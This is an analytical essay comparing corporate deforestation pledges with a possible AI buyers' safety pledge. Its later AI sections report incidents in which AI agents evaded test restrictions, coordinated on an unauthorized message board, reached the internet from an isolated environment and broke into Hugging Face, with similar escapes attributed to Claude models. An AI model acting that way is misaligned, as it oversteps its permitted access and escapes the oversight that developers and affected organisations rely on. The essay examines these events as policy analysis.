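The soy traders also shared one monitoring system and one blacklist. Palm oil refiners with pledges had nearly as large a share of their market but policed their growers separately, so a suspended grower could often sell to another refiner.

A soy farmer who planted one field on newly cleared land risked losing the sale of his whole crop. Most palm oil pledges instead relied on certification, which often allows a system called mass balance. Under this system, a mill that buys 60 tonnes of certified oil and 40 tonnes of uncertified oil can mix them and sell 60 tonnes as certified, so the growers of the other 40 tonnes keep their customer. Jopke and Schoneveld argue that this gives growers less reason to follow the standard in full.

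Soy farmers could also comply cheaply, but low cost helps only if the cheapest way to comply also prevents the harm. Farmers who planted on old pasture spared at least the forest they would otherwise have cleared for soy. But a company could meet an RE100 target by buying certificates from an old dam, without adding any new power plants.

Finally, soy farmers were still clearing a lot of forest when the moratorium began, but palm growers, whether or not the pledges covered them, had nearly stopped by the time companies were enforcing their policies.

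### The Consumer Goods Forum's missed goal

The Consumer Goods Forum's 2010 goal of zero net deforestation by 2020 applied to roughly 400 member companies. "Net" meant replanting in one place could make up for clearing in another. The members had a great deal of market power close to the consumer. According to Eco-Business' *Turning collective commitment into action*, 55 of them controlled 37.3% of the world's cosmetics and personal care business.

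The Forum's members had much less power over farmers and no shared blacklist. They mostly tried to clean up their own supply chains through certification. As of 2016, only 20% to 25% of the members with sustainability commitments had a plan with numbers, dates and a means of enforcement, according to Lambin, Gibbs and colleagues in *The role of supply-chain initiatives in reducing deforestation* (2018).

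In 2019 Greenpeace asked 66 companies to name their suppliers of cattle, soy, palm oil and other products, and concluded that none could demonstrate a "meaningful effort" to end deforestation in its supply chain (Mongabay (2019)). This was a demanding test, because a company that couldn't trace its suppliers would fail it even if those suppliers had stopped clearing forest. But others also expected the Forum to miss its goal, including CDP, which helps run RE100, and Global Canopy, a British nonprofit that ranks the 500 companies with the most influence on deforestation.

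The following year, Forum official Didier Bergeret admitted to FoodNavigator that members had fallen short, and blamed their reliance on certifying individual supply chains (*Food giants launch new deforestation pledge after missing 2020 objectives*, 2020). Nestlé said that 85% of its key raw materials were verified as deforestation-free by March 2020, and moved its own deadline to the end of 2022.

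The companies had found that their coverage was too low. The Forum explained in its *Forest Positive Coalition of Action Key Messages* (2021) that other buyers still wanted crops from cleared land and local people could still earn money by clearing it, which "limits our leverage". It added that deforestation would continue even if all 20 members of its new coalition cleaned up their supply chains.

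Nobody has measured whether the pledge saved any forest, but it may have done some good even though it missed its goal of zero. Global Canopy's *Consumer Goods Forum will not achieve deforestation goal* (2019) credits it with prompting some companies to act. Several collective agreements, including the New York Declaration on Forests, followed the pledge.

The new coalition, which began with 17 companies in 2020, fixed one weakness by asking suppliers and traders to apply the rule to everything they sell. But it still covered little of the market. Its members accounted for 3% of the world's production of palm oil, soy, beef, and pulp, paper and fiber packaging, according to CSRwire (2023). By January 2026 the coalition had 22 members, three-quarters of which publicly disclosed their progress on its recommended measures. Many companies across the wider industry had set 2025 as their next deadline,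 and Global Canopy found that they had missed it too. Of the 500 companies it assessed, it rated only 19 as leaders.

### Brazil's cattle agreements

Beef causes more deforestation than any other farm product, so a working pledge on cattle would have done more to reduce deforestation than one on soy. In 2009 the largest meatpackers in the Brazilian Amazon agreed to stop buying from ranches that cleared forest after that year. They had many of the soy traders' advantages, including access to the same government satellite data and land register. Ranchers were also clearing plenty of forest at the time.

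Under the meatpackers' agreements, slaughterhouses with a third of the business in the state of Pará stopped buying from direct suppliers with new clearings and encouraged ranchers to register their land. The companies now monitor direct suppliers that fatten more than half of the cattle slaughtered in the Brazilian Amazon. Yet by 2014 the agreements had made no average difference to forest cover around the participating slaughterhouses in Mato Grosso and Pará, according to a study that Lambin and colleagues cite, and clearing had moved to nearby properties.

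Cattle are harder to trace than soy because a calf may be born on one ranch, raised on another and fattened on a third, and the meatpacker checks only the last one. A rancher can clear forest for his breeding herd and sell the calves to a neighbor whose pasture is 30 years old. The neighbor's land passes the satellite check, so the meatpacker can buy the animals and truthfully report that all its direct suppliers comply. A rancher with two properties can do the same by moving cattle from one to the other before selling them. Ranchers can also sell to slaughterhouses that never signed a pledge.

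In 2017, scandals in Brazil's meat industry showed that records of indirect suppliers were unreliable. The meatpacker JBS has since backtracked on some of its promises, according to Mongabay's *Corporate giants fall short on forest protection commitments* (2025).

The cattle agreements fit the idea that coverage matters, since ranchers could sell to other slaughterhouses. They also add to the condition on monitoring, which has to reach the place where the harm happens. The soy working group could do this by looking for soy fields on satellite maps. However, the forest study stops in 2014, and its average across two large states could hide places where the agreements did some good.

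### The published criteria

Garrett and colleagues listed 11 criteria for an effective zero-deforestation commitment. Half of the group came from universities, and most of the others from conservation organizations and nonprofit research institutions. They rated 52 existing commitments against the criteria as a group, using 2016 data. The last column of the table applies the same criteria to the soy moratorium, based partly on their own description of it.

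| Criterion | How well the 52 commitments met it | Soy moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all clearing, with no offsets | Moderately | Met |
| Broad definition of forest | Well | Amazon forest only |
| Working system to monitor suppliers | Moderately | Met for direct suppliers |
| Reliable forest maps | Moderately | Met |
| Supportive laws, politics and finance | Moderately | Met at first |
| Region with rapid clearing for farms | Moderately | Met |
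| Large share of the global market | Poorly | Large share in the Amazon only |
| Early cut-off date and deadline | Moderately | Met |
| All regions at risk | Poorly | Amazon only |
| Responsibility for indirect suppliers | Well | Direct suppliers only |
| Many forest-risk products | Well | Soy only |

The 52 commitments did best on breadth, with 85% applying to all the commodities the company handled. A company can easily write a policy that covers every product and supplier. The soy moratorium was much narrower, but it had a way to find violations and a penalty for them. About 88% of the commitments relied on certification, while only 3% used the moratorium or the main cattle agreement to exclude suppliers.

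Breadth still matters. Garrett and colleagues distinguish between removing deforestation from one company's supply chain, stopping deforestation for a crop across a region, and reducing it worldwide. The moratorium worked well in its region, but its narrow scope let some of the clearing move elsewhere. They also note that stricter rules may discourage companies from joining, so a pledge that scores better on one criterion may do worse on another. They suspect that many companies prefer a weak global promise to a strong regional one because the weak one requires less change to what they already do.

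Lambin and colleagues attribute the different results of exclusion and certification to the farms each one reaches. A trader that excludes suppliers treats every farm as eligible until someone finds a violation, so the rule applies to all farms at once. Certification covers only farms that come forward and prove they comply, and the first to do so often have little left to change. Forestry certification had little or no effect on deforestation in Mexico, Cameroon and Peru, but reduced it in Chile and Indonesia.

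An exclusion rule also worked in Chile. After campaigners pressured retailers, the country's three largest forestry companies agreed to stop replacing native forest with plantations. Deforestation on their land then fell significantly compared with other forestry properties. This agreement was easier to carry out than the moratorium, because the companies that made the promise controlled the land.

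The cattle agreements show why a pledge should not be judged by how many criteria it meets. They meet most of the same criteria as the soy moratorium, and Garrett and colleagues rank the monitoring systems of both as the most robust. But the cattle agreements left calf ranches unchecked, which gave ranchers an easy way around the rule, and the agreements' other strengths could not make up for that.

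Both papers also leave out competition law, one of the main reasons the moratorium ended. Neither discusses whether competing buyers may lawfully adopt the same rule, yet high coverage and a shared blacklist exposed the soy traders to a cartel complaint. Garrett and colleagues warned that changing policies could undermine a commitment, but they described politics in the Amazon as supportive. Mato Grosso passed its tax law about five years later.

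### How little four cases can prove

Only one of the four cases was a clear success, so we cannot tell which of the five conditions were necessary, and a different list of five could fit the cases just as well. The moratorium also had other advantages that might explain its success. It took farmers by surprise, covered a crop that stays in one place, and began while the Brazilian government was cracking down on illegal clearing.

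Researchers also had a better comparison group for the moratorium than for the other pledges, so some of the contrast in the first table may reflect which effects were easiest to measure.

The published criteria are weaker support than they appear. Gibbs, Heilmayr and Rausch, who studied the soy moratorium, helped write both papers. Garrett and colleagues based their list on theory and earlier research, and say that the spillovers of different kinds of commitment remain mostly unstudied. Their criteria agree with the soy case partly because the same people were judging the same evidence.

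The best-supported conditions are monitoring and harm that a pledge can still prevent. The soy study found different effects on monitored and unmonitored land, and the cattle agreements failed where monitoring stopped. Palm oil certification reduced clearing while other growers were still clearing a lot. The case for high coverage rests more on economic reasoning, although the Forum's experience supports it. No study has tested whether excluding a whole farm works better than refusing a single shipment.

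### Whether pledges need law behind them

The successful pledges depended heavily on public policy that was already in place. The soy traders relied on the government's satellites and land records, while Indonesian officials made it harder for palm oil buyers to carry out their checks. Lambin and colleagues cite research from other industries in which the quality of a country's regulation predicted how well voluntary schemes worked. A pledge may not need a law that imposes the same rule, but it seems to need a government that provides information and doesn't penalize companies for using it.

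The European Union has written a similar rule into law. Its Deforestation Regulation, adopted in 2023, covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, along with products such as leather and chocolate. Companies may sell these goods in the EU, or export them from it, only if the goods come from land not deforested after 31 December 2020 and their producers obeyed local law. The company that first brings the goods to market must collect the coordinates of every plot where they were produced, assess the risk of a violation and file a statement in an EU database. According to *Deforestation Regulation Officially Postponed Again* (Nawaro, 2026), penalties may include fines of at least 4% of a company's EU turnover, confiscation of goods and temporary bans on trading.

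The law was due to apply from 30 December 2024, but the EU postponed it by a year, and then by another year in December 2025. The official reasons included a database that could not yet handle the volume of information, and trading partners and small farmers said they were not ready, according to The Standard's *EU anti-deforestation law delayed for second year*. The second amendment also exempted books and newspapers and ended the requirement for companies further along the supply chain to file separate statements.

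The EU's deforestation regulation is currently due to apply from 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and from 30 June 2027 for the smallest. The European Commission told stakeholders that it did not want to reopen the law again, according to Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Deforestation-free Products (EUDR)*. In July it adopted measures on which products the law covers. Condon (2026) reported in *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* that a September briefing for Australian exporters appeared to remove any doubt about the start date. On 7 October, HotNews.ro was still asking whether companies were ready, in *30 decembrie 2026* (2026).

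The law has some clear advantages over the moratorium. It applies to every company in the European market, including those that would never have signed a pledge. A trader that follows a law has made no agreement with its competitors, so a cartel complaint would be hard to bring. For beef, the requirement to locate every plot should cover the calf ranches that the meatpackers left out.

But the EU law is weaker on two points than the moratorium was. The EU buys only a small share of the Amazon's soy and Indonesia's palm oil, and the law judges the plot where a crop grew, not the whole farm.

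### Preparing the way for law, or putting it off

Garrett and colleagues see voluntary commitments as a testing ground for rules that governments can later make binding. Companies find out what is practical, and officials can learn from their monitoring. The EU law uses several of the soy working group's methods, including a fixed cut-off date and checks on individual plots of land, though lawmakers may not have copied them from the group. Companies that already keep their promises may also want a law so that competitors face the same costs. Henriette Walz of the Rainforest Alliance, which certifies farms, argued in 2020 that mandatory checks would "level the playing field" for them.

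The opposite worry is that companies make promises to keep governments from acting. A government under pressure over deforestation can point to an industry's promise and wait to see whether it works. Garrett and colleagues warn against treating voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation, and say that companies often adopt them to protect their brands and guard against regulatory risk. The Consumer Goods Forum's promise gave its members ten years, and the EU adopted its deforestation law only in 2023, three years after that deadline. This timing is only weak evidence for the worry, because trade politics and the difficulty of tracing crops could also explain the delay.

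A law can also become a reason to drop a pledge, as the Forest Code did when Brazil's soy industry first planned to end the moratorium.

The EU law seems to have affected companies before it applied to anyone. *EUDR is starting to steer company actions despite slow progress* (Mongabay, 2026) reports that Global Canopy's 2026 assessment found that some companies had made progress preparing for the law and that more had systems for tracing their supplies. Global Canopy campaigns for the law and relies on what companies choose to publish, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The same assessment found that 14 companies retreated in 2025 from earlier commitments. Experts told Mongabay that uncertainty about the law discouraged companies from investing in checks on their suppliers. Many companies had already prepared for the 2025 start date, and the postponement rewarded competitors that had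 waited.

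## What companies and governments that buy AI ask of its developers

As of December 2026, no group of AI buyers appears to have made a pledge like the soy moratorium, promising to buy only from frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) that meet a safety condition. There could be a little-noticed pledge within a single industry, such as banking or health care. Individual buyers do set conditions in their contracts, but the published conditions mostly protect the buyer.

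### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI models at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got around the restrictions on an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for solutions to the test problems, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents (AI models working without step-by-step human direction) had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board and about 700 had joined the attack.

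In the forest cases, public evidence of harm led large customers to press their suppliers. In the OpenAI case, the pressure came mostly from people who weren't acting as customers. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described calls from within the industry for a fuller account. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reported that policy and research leaders wanted an independent investigation.

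A coalition of state attorneys general made the strongest demand. They told OpenAI to stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that such tests were safe, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. A buyers' pledge might include the same demand, but the attorneys general relied on consumer protection and privacy law rather than their states' spending on AI.

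Some large buyers did sign a joint statement. On 27 August, the day after publishing its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI released an open letter on defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks, which grew from more than 100 signatories to more than 150. They included the AI sellers Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also major banks, Visa and Mastercard, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026).

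The signatories asked frontier developers for money, training, practical help and access to their models, especially for hospitals, water utilities and other essential services with small budgets. They also wanted developers to make AI agents traceable and to share what they know about monitoring them, which bears more directly on what went wrong in July. The nearest thing to a purchasing rule in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* is a request that every organization "raise the security bar for what you buy, build, and deploy", with each organization deciding how high to set it.

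No signatory promised to stop buying from anyone, and the letter has no deadlines or binding requirements. Much of what it recommends would bring developers more customers. TechInformed noted that some signatories were already using the letter to promote their own products.

### Risk to the buyer and risk to the public

If a hospital uses an AI model to summarize patients' records, the model might leak the records, get a dose wrong or stop working during a busy night. The hospital has a strong reason to cover these product risks in its contract because it would face the complaints and lawsuits.

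The same model might also help a stranger attack a water utility, or its developer might lose control of a more capable version during a test. The hospital would probably lose nothing in either case, and a contract about its own service would give it no say over these risks to the public. Even a customer with excellent data protection from OpenAI could not have prevented the July break-in, which happened in a test inside the company.

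Companies that bought goods produced on cleared forest land were in a similar position. Feeding chickens soy from newly cleared land did not make the meat any worse, and McDonald's had little reason to ask about the soy until Greenpeace linked the company's brand to the clearing.

Private contracts for AI are rarely public, so it is hard to know how many companies ask about anything beyond product risk. Legal advice gives some idea of their concerns. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* lists questions that regulators, insurers, customers and boards are likely to ask a company after an incident. These include which system acted, on whose authority and with what permissions, and whether the company has logs to reconstruct what happened. A company that expects these questions may demand better logs from its supplier, but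 it has less reason to ask how the supplier tests unreleased models.

### The US government's contract terms

The most detailed public example of a buyer's terms comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies. Its contract clause for large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, took effect on 19 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets the agency use new terms before completing formal rulemaking. The clause applies when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

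| What the contractor or the government may or must do | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|
| Contractor may not train models on government data without permission, and must keep it separate and delete it when the contract ends | Misuse or leaks of the buyer's data |
| Contractor must report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours | Leaks of the buyer's data |
| Contractor must provide means of human oversight and a summary of the steps the system recorded | Errors in the buyer's work |
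| Contractor must make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty | Errors in the buyer's work |
| Contractor must use American systems as far as possible and disclose changes made for foreign governments | Foreign influence over the buyer's systems |
| Contractor must report within seven days any material change that weakens safety guardrails | Mainly risk to the buyer, but possibly also to the public |
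| Government may test the model for safety, bias and truthfulness, and suspend its use at any time | Mainly risk to the buyer, but possibly also to the public |

The terms on weakened guardrails and government testing come closest to protecting the public. If a developer made its model more willing to help with hacking, the contractor might have to tell the government within a week, and the government could stop using the model. But the developer could still make the change and sell the model to everyone else. A break-in like the one in July would probably fall under the 72-hour rule only if it put government data at risk.

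The terms may also not apply to the developer at all. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that contractors must pass the requirements on only to subcontractors that handle government data. If a contractor downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the company that trained the model may never handle that data. The contractor must use its best efforts to vet its subcontractors, but the developer may not be one of them. Brazil's meatpackers left a similar gap by not checking calf ranches.

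GSA's terms became less strict as companies commented on them. A March 2026 draft prohibited AI components made or controlled outside the United States, but a June revision replaced the ban with a requirement to favor American systems. The June draft also required contractors to "ensure" that their models met a set of "unbiased AI" principles. The final text mostly drops that language and requires only reasonable efforts at accuracy. It also caps what a contractor may owe for shutting down a system at 25% of the order's value when the government ends the order for cause. However, GSA gained a broader right to suspend a model, which the June draft had allowed only until the contractor fixed performance problems.

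The government is also expanding its ability to test models. On 18 March 2026, GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that develops ways to measure the capabilities and security of leading AI models. The agreement supports USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can try out and compare AI systems. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year.

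CAISI will help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and try models out on real government work. The two bodies will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies, so that many agencies can share one group of specialists, much as the soy traders shared a working group. But GSA described the goal as helping agencies adopt AI faster, more securely and with more confidence. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) lists performance, security and functionality as the areas to evaluate. Neither announcement mentions a test that a model must pass before an agency can buy it, or any check on how its developer handles unreleased models.

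### When the Pentagon wanted fewer limits

A government buyer can also use its purchasing power to press a developer to remove restrictions. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its systems and its contractors' work.

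Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026 under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled in Anthropic's favor on one of them. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

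On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", while the law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge thought the law in the Washington case also required malicious intent.

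The Pentagon argued that a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and cost lives. The government showed that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court found the concern reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals the court cited. Under the court's reasoning, though, a developer's limits on how customers use its model can themselves count as a security risk.

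The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. It had also asked some contractors to certify that they weren't using them. Greenpeace used the same method on soy, but the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions. Anthropic went to court instead of accepting the term, and in mid-November it was still contesting the appeals ruling.

The dispute also resembles the one over Mato Grosso's tax law, because in both cases a government objected to a private company setting limits stricter than the law's. The Pentagon had a more practical reason, however, since a military commander needs to know whether a tool will work. Its dispute with Anthropic was over what the customer could do with the model and had little to do with how carefully Anthropic trained or tested it.

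GSA briefly proposed a similar rule for civilian purchases. Its March draft would have given the government the right to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) links the draft to the government's break with Anthropic. But the clause, in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is dated February, so GSA probably wrote it before Hegseth acted.

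*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that contractors objected to much of the draft and that the June version dropped both terms. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause still overrides a contractor's terms of service where the two conflict. So within one year, parts of the same government punished a developer for its restrictions and required contractors to report any weakening of their guardrails.

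### What developers have promised

Most public promises about AI safety come from the companies that sell AI. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test new models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. At first these promises covered only models more powerful than any already released.

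At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others each agreed to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* notes that the commitments are voluntary and that companies may change their approach as the science develops. Companies also choose their own thresholds, so they can raise any they find inconvenient.

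The Trusted Tech Alliance, which companies launched at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, is closer to what customers have been asking for. Its members promise to develop their products securely, submit them to independent or national risk assessments, disclose vulnerabilities and obey local law. *Cohere, Microsoft, among firms launching group promising trustworthy tech* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, presented the alliance as a response to countries that fear losing access to foreign technology. Losing access is mainly a product risk, since a country that depends on an American AI system would suffer if Washington had it turned off. Smith acknowledged that the members would in effect be checking their own compliance.

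After the Hugging Face break-in, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir and dozens of other companies announced another voluntary safety alliance. *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argued that the break-in proved such initiatives could not replace government action.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", though it has no legal force.

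| Promise | Who made it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 technology companies, including Apple from 2024 | Nobody appointed |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Leading AI developers and other technology companies | The companies publish what they do, apart from sensitive information |
| Trusted Tech Alliance, February 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, SAP and others | The companies themselves |
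| White House accord, September 2026 | Six large AI and chip companies | Outside auditors, with no legal penalty |

All four promises lack the threat of lost sales that makes a buyers' pledge effective. A developer that breaks one loses a sale only if a customer happens to notice.

### How well developers have kept their promises

The most thorough published check covers the 2023 commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions using the commitments' own wording. One question was whether a company had a program to detect threats from its own staff. The researchers searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each question where they found enough evidence.

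The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff, so it had less time than the others to act or write about what it had done.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's controls. The average score was 17%, or about 8 of 48 points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored some points, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

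These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ a good deal from what they do. The researchers acknowledge that a company with excellent security could score zero because it kept the details secret from thieves. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence. Some of the 16 companies mostly do not develop models, so protecting weights may hardly apply to them. The 54% therefore probably underestimates how far the companies complied, but it is a fair measure of how much a customer could verify.

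A high score would not prove that the commitments changed anything either. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and large developers may have been testing their models and publishing the results anyway. Indonesia's palm oil pledges raised the same problem of additionality, and there is no obvious group of similar AI developers without commitments for comparison. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies explain what they did differently because of a commitment.

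Anthropic is a clearer case of a company withdrawing a promise. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed the pledge in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change was separate from its dispute with the Pentagon, in which it kept its limits on how the military could use Claude.

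Anthropic's new policy takes into account that a developer that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. Signatories may change their approach, so the new policy may not break the wording of that promise, but it is hard to reconcile with its purpose. No large customer appears to have made its purchases depend on the pause pledge, so Anthropic could drop it without breaking a contract or losing an obvious sale.

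## Whether AI buyers could form a pledge on safety

A pledge by AI buyers would need the same parts as the soy moratorium: a condition, a start date, a verifier, a blacklist and enough signatories to have an effect. The right-hand column below gives a hypothetical version of each.

| Part | Soy moratorium | Possible AI pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | No soy from Amazon land cleared after the cut-off date | Developers let outside evaluators examine how they train and use their most capable models, and report serious incidents |
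| Start date | July 2006, later moved to July 2008 | A fixed future date, covering all training under way on that day |
| Verifier | A working group with government satellite data and land records | Evaluators whom the developer cannot pick or dismiss |
| Blacklist | Farms with soy on newly cleared land | Developers that refuse access or conceal an incident |
| Signatories | Traders buying about 90% of the Amazon's soy | Large business customers, perhaps 40% of a developer's revenue |

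Some palm oil companies may have cleared forest early to get ahead of certification, and a developer could likewise start a large training run just before the pledge took effect. If the pledge covered all training under way on the start date, developers would gain little by hurrying. A start date in the past wouldn't work, because a developer can't admit evaluators to a run that has already finished.

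The blacklist needs more care than it did for soy. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models also got out of supposedly sealed tests and into other organizations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If buyers had excluded any developer whose models did this, they would have lost two of their main suppliers in one summer, and every developer would have had a reason to hide the next incident. Buyers would do better to blacklist a developer for hiding an incident or turning evaluators away, and to resume buying once an evaluator was satisfied. Nestlé and Unilever similarly resumed buying from Golden Agri after it changed its forest policy.

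### Danger before any sale

Customers tend to ask about the product they are buying, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the Hugging Face break-in mostly to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The trouble started in training, two months before the break-in. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store, and on 26 May another reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be cut off from it.

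According to OpenAI, the events did not affect customer data or how its products worked, so customers would have had no grounds for complaint even under a strict contract on privacy and reliability. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The models were being tested with reduced safeguards, so a buyer that examined only the version on sale would have learned little about how they behaved in these tests.

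The condition therefore has to apply to the whole developer, including its training runs, its internal tests and the models it keeps for itself. This goes further than the soy moratorium, which left farmers free to clear forest for other uses. A pledge that covered only the models on sale would leave a similar gap, and would not have covered most of the July break-in.

### What each condition would cost

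Buyers could ask for several things, and some would cost a developer far more than others.

| Condition | Main cost to the developer | What it might have done about the July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety reports | Staff time | Little, if the reports covered only released models |
| Disclose serious incidents | Embarrassment and lawsuits | Given a warning in May, if staff had seen the significance |
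| Admit outside evaluators | Some loss of secrecy | Caught the unauthorized messages during training |
| Delay or halt a training run | Lost sales and idle computers | Prevented it, if the halt came in time |

Disclosing incidents takes little work, but what gets disclosed depends on who decides which incidents are serious. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating, and the company resumed testing. If OpenAI had promised to report whatever its leaders considered serious, it might have reported nothing in May. Buyers would do better to list the events that a developer must report, such as any agent reaching the internet without permission. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general says the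 Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, but if even a fraction of it is right, customers have heard about very few of the incidents.

Outside evaluation costs little money. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers investigated the break-in over six days at OpenAI, taking no fee but using about $400,000 of free access to its models. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Developers worry more about their secrets than about the cost. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside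 reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Halting a training run could cost billions. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45%, or about $5.2 billion, in three months. A developer growing this fast could lose much of that growth if it paused for three months while its rivals released better models. It would also have to pay for computing power it had already booked. The Indian Express cites a New York Times count that values Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centers at up to $807 billion over the next decade, although some of them are conditional.

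Buyers would also struggle to say when a training run should stop. Soy traders could check satellite images for cleared forest, but no agreed measurement shows when training has become too dangerous.

If buyers settled for the easiest conditions, a developer could publish reports, admit evaluators and otherwise carry on as before, much as RE100 members could buy certificates from old dams. As a compromise, each developer could state in advance which test results would make it stop training, and evaluators could report publicly whether it kept its word. The leading developers already promised in Seoul to set such thresholds. A buyer pledge would add an outsider to check compliance and customers who would leave if the developer ignored its thresholds.

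### How much revenue would be at stake

Suppose 40 of a developer's 100 in revenue comes from companies that have signed the pledge. Some of them would find reasons to stay, because moving their software to another model takes work. If those that would switch account for a third of the 40, the developer risks losing about 13.

Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026, and its figures can replace some of these invented ones. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September. Together they accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest, according to the research firm Sacra. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue, and none provided more than 10%, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s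 IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026).

| Who signs | Share of the supplier's sales | Share of signatories who switch | At stake, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 40 | One third | 13 |
| Anthropic's five largest customers | 25 | One third | 8 |
| All Anthropic customers above $100,000 a year | 74 | One third | 25 |
| The same customers | 74 | All | 74 |
| Soy traders in the Amazon | 90 | Nearly all | Up to 90 |

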